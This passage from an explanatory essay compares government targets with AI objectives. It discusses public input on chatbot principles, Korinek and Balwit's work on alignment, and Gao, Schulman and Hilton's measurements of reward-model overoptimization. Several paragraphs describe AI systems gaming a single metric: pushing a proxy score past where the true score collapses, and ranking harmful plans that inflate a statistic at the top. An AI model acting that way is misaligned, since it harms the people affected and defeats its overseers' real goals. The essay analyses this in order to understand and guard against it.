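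Public consultation on AI can also leave out disagreements between groups. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own, and it was just as good at language and mathematics. But the organisers kept statements that people with different outlooks agreed on and left out those that divided them. Leaving out divisive statements is sensible when writing rules for a chatbot that everyone will use, but it would make it hard to discover which group an economic policy might harm.

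*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes a system that does what its operator wants from one that considers everyone it affects. Facebook asked its users which posts they found meaningful, but not whether meaningful posts were the right objective, and it did not ask people who never used Facebook. Stray admits that nobody knows how to ask a billion people such a question. A more manageable approach would be to ask the groups most likely to lose out which outcomes they could not accept, and to use their answers to set minimum standards, even if nobody else shares their concern.

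### Stopping before the maximum

Government targets usually set a level to reach. Minnesota aimed to vaccinate 90 percent of its two-year-olds, and England aimed to have no patient wait more than six months. Once officials reached that level, they could turn to other work. An instruction to maximize a figure sets no such level, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens without one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large model play the part of the human judge, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then selected answers that the imitations rated highly. In one set of experiments, the judge's score followed a simple curve:

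true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's ordinary ones, and *a* and *b* depend on the quality of the imitation. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5, falls to zero when *d* is 10, and then becomes negative, while the imitation's score keeps rising. With better imitations, the true score peaked at a larger *d*.

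Stopping at the peak is easy if someone can see the true score, as Gao and colleagues could. A government would have to watch a measure withheld from the system and stop when it no longer improved. For clean air, detecting the peak might take days. For healthy life expectancy, it could take years, so the only safe course would be to set a modest goal in advance and forgo some of the possible benefits.

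### What slow officials contributed

Korinek and Balwit observe that people have many goals and automatically weigh them against one another. A hospital manager told to shorten waits also wants patients to live, dislikes lying and wants to keep the doctors' respect, though none of this is written into the target. An AI system may pursue its one goal at the expense of the others, and Korinek and Balwit expect this to matter more as systems become more powerful.

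Officials' slowness also protected people, because it limited how many plans they could consider. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would raise a statistic enormously by doing serious harm. An official who thinks of ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one like that, and would probably reject it. An AI system that ranks 100,000 plans by their effect on the statistic will find about ten such plans and put them at the top of its list.

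The reforms that relied least on officials' good intentions carry over best to AI. Outside statisticians, second measures and firm limits all guard against cheating. New Zealand's well-being objectives relied on ministers wanting to take them seriously, and they had little effect even on people.

The contrast between officials and AI systems has limits. Officials in Bristol and Washington had ordinary human values and did harm anyway. Korinek and Balwit point out that parents, managers and religions also try to give people the right goals instead of only rewarding them, and developers train language models to care about more than one number. Unlike health ministers, developers can also put the same system through a simulated difficult year a thousand times and read a record of everything it did, although the simulated patients will only be as complicated as the simulation's writers made them.
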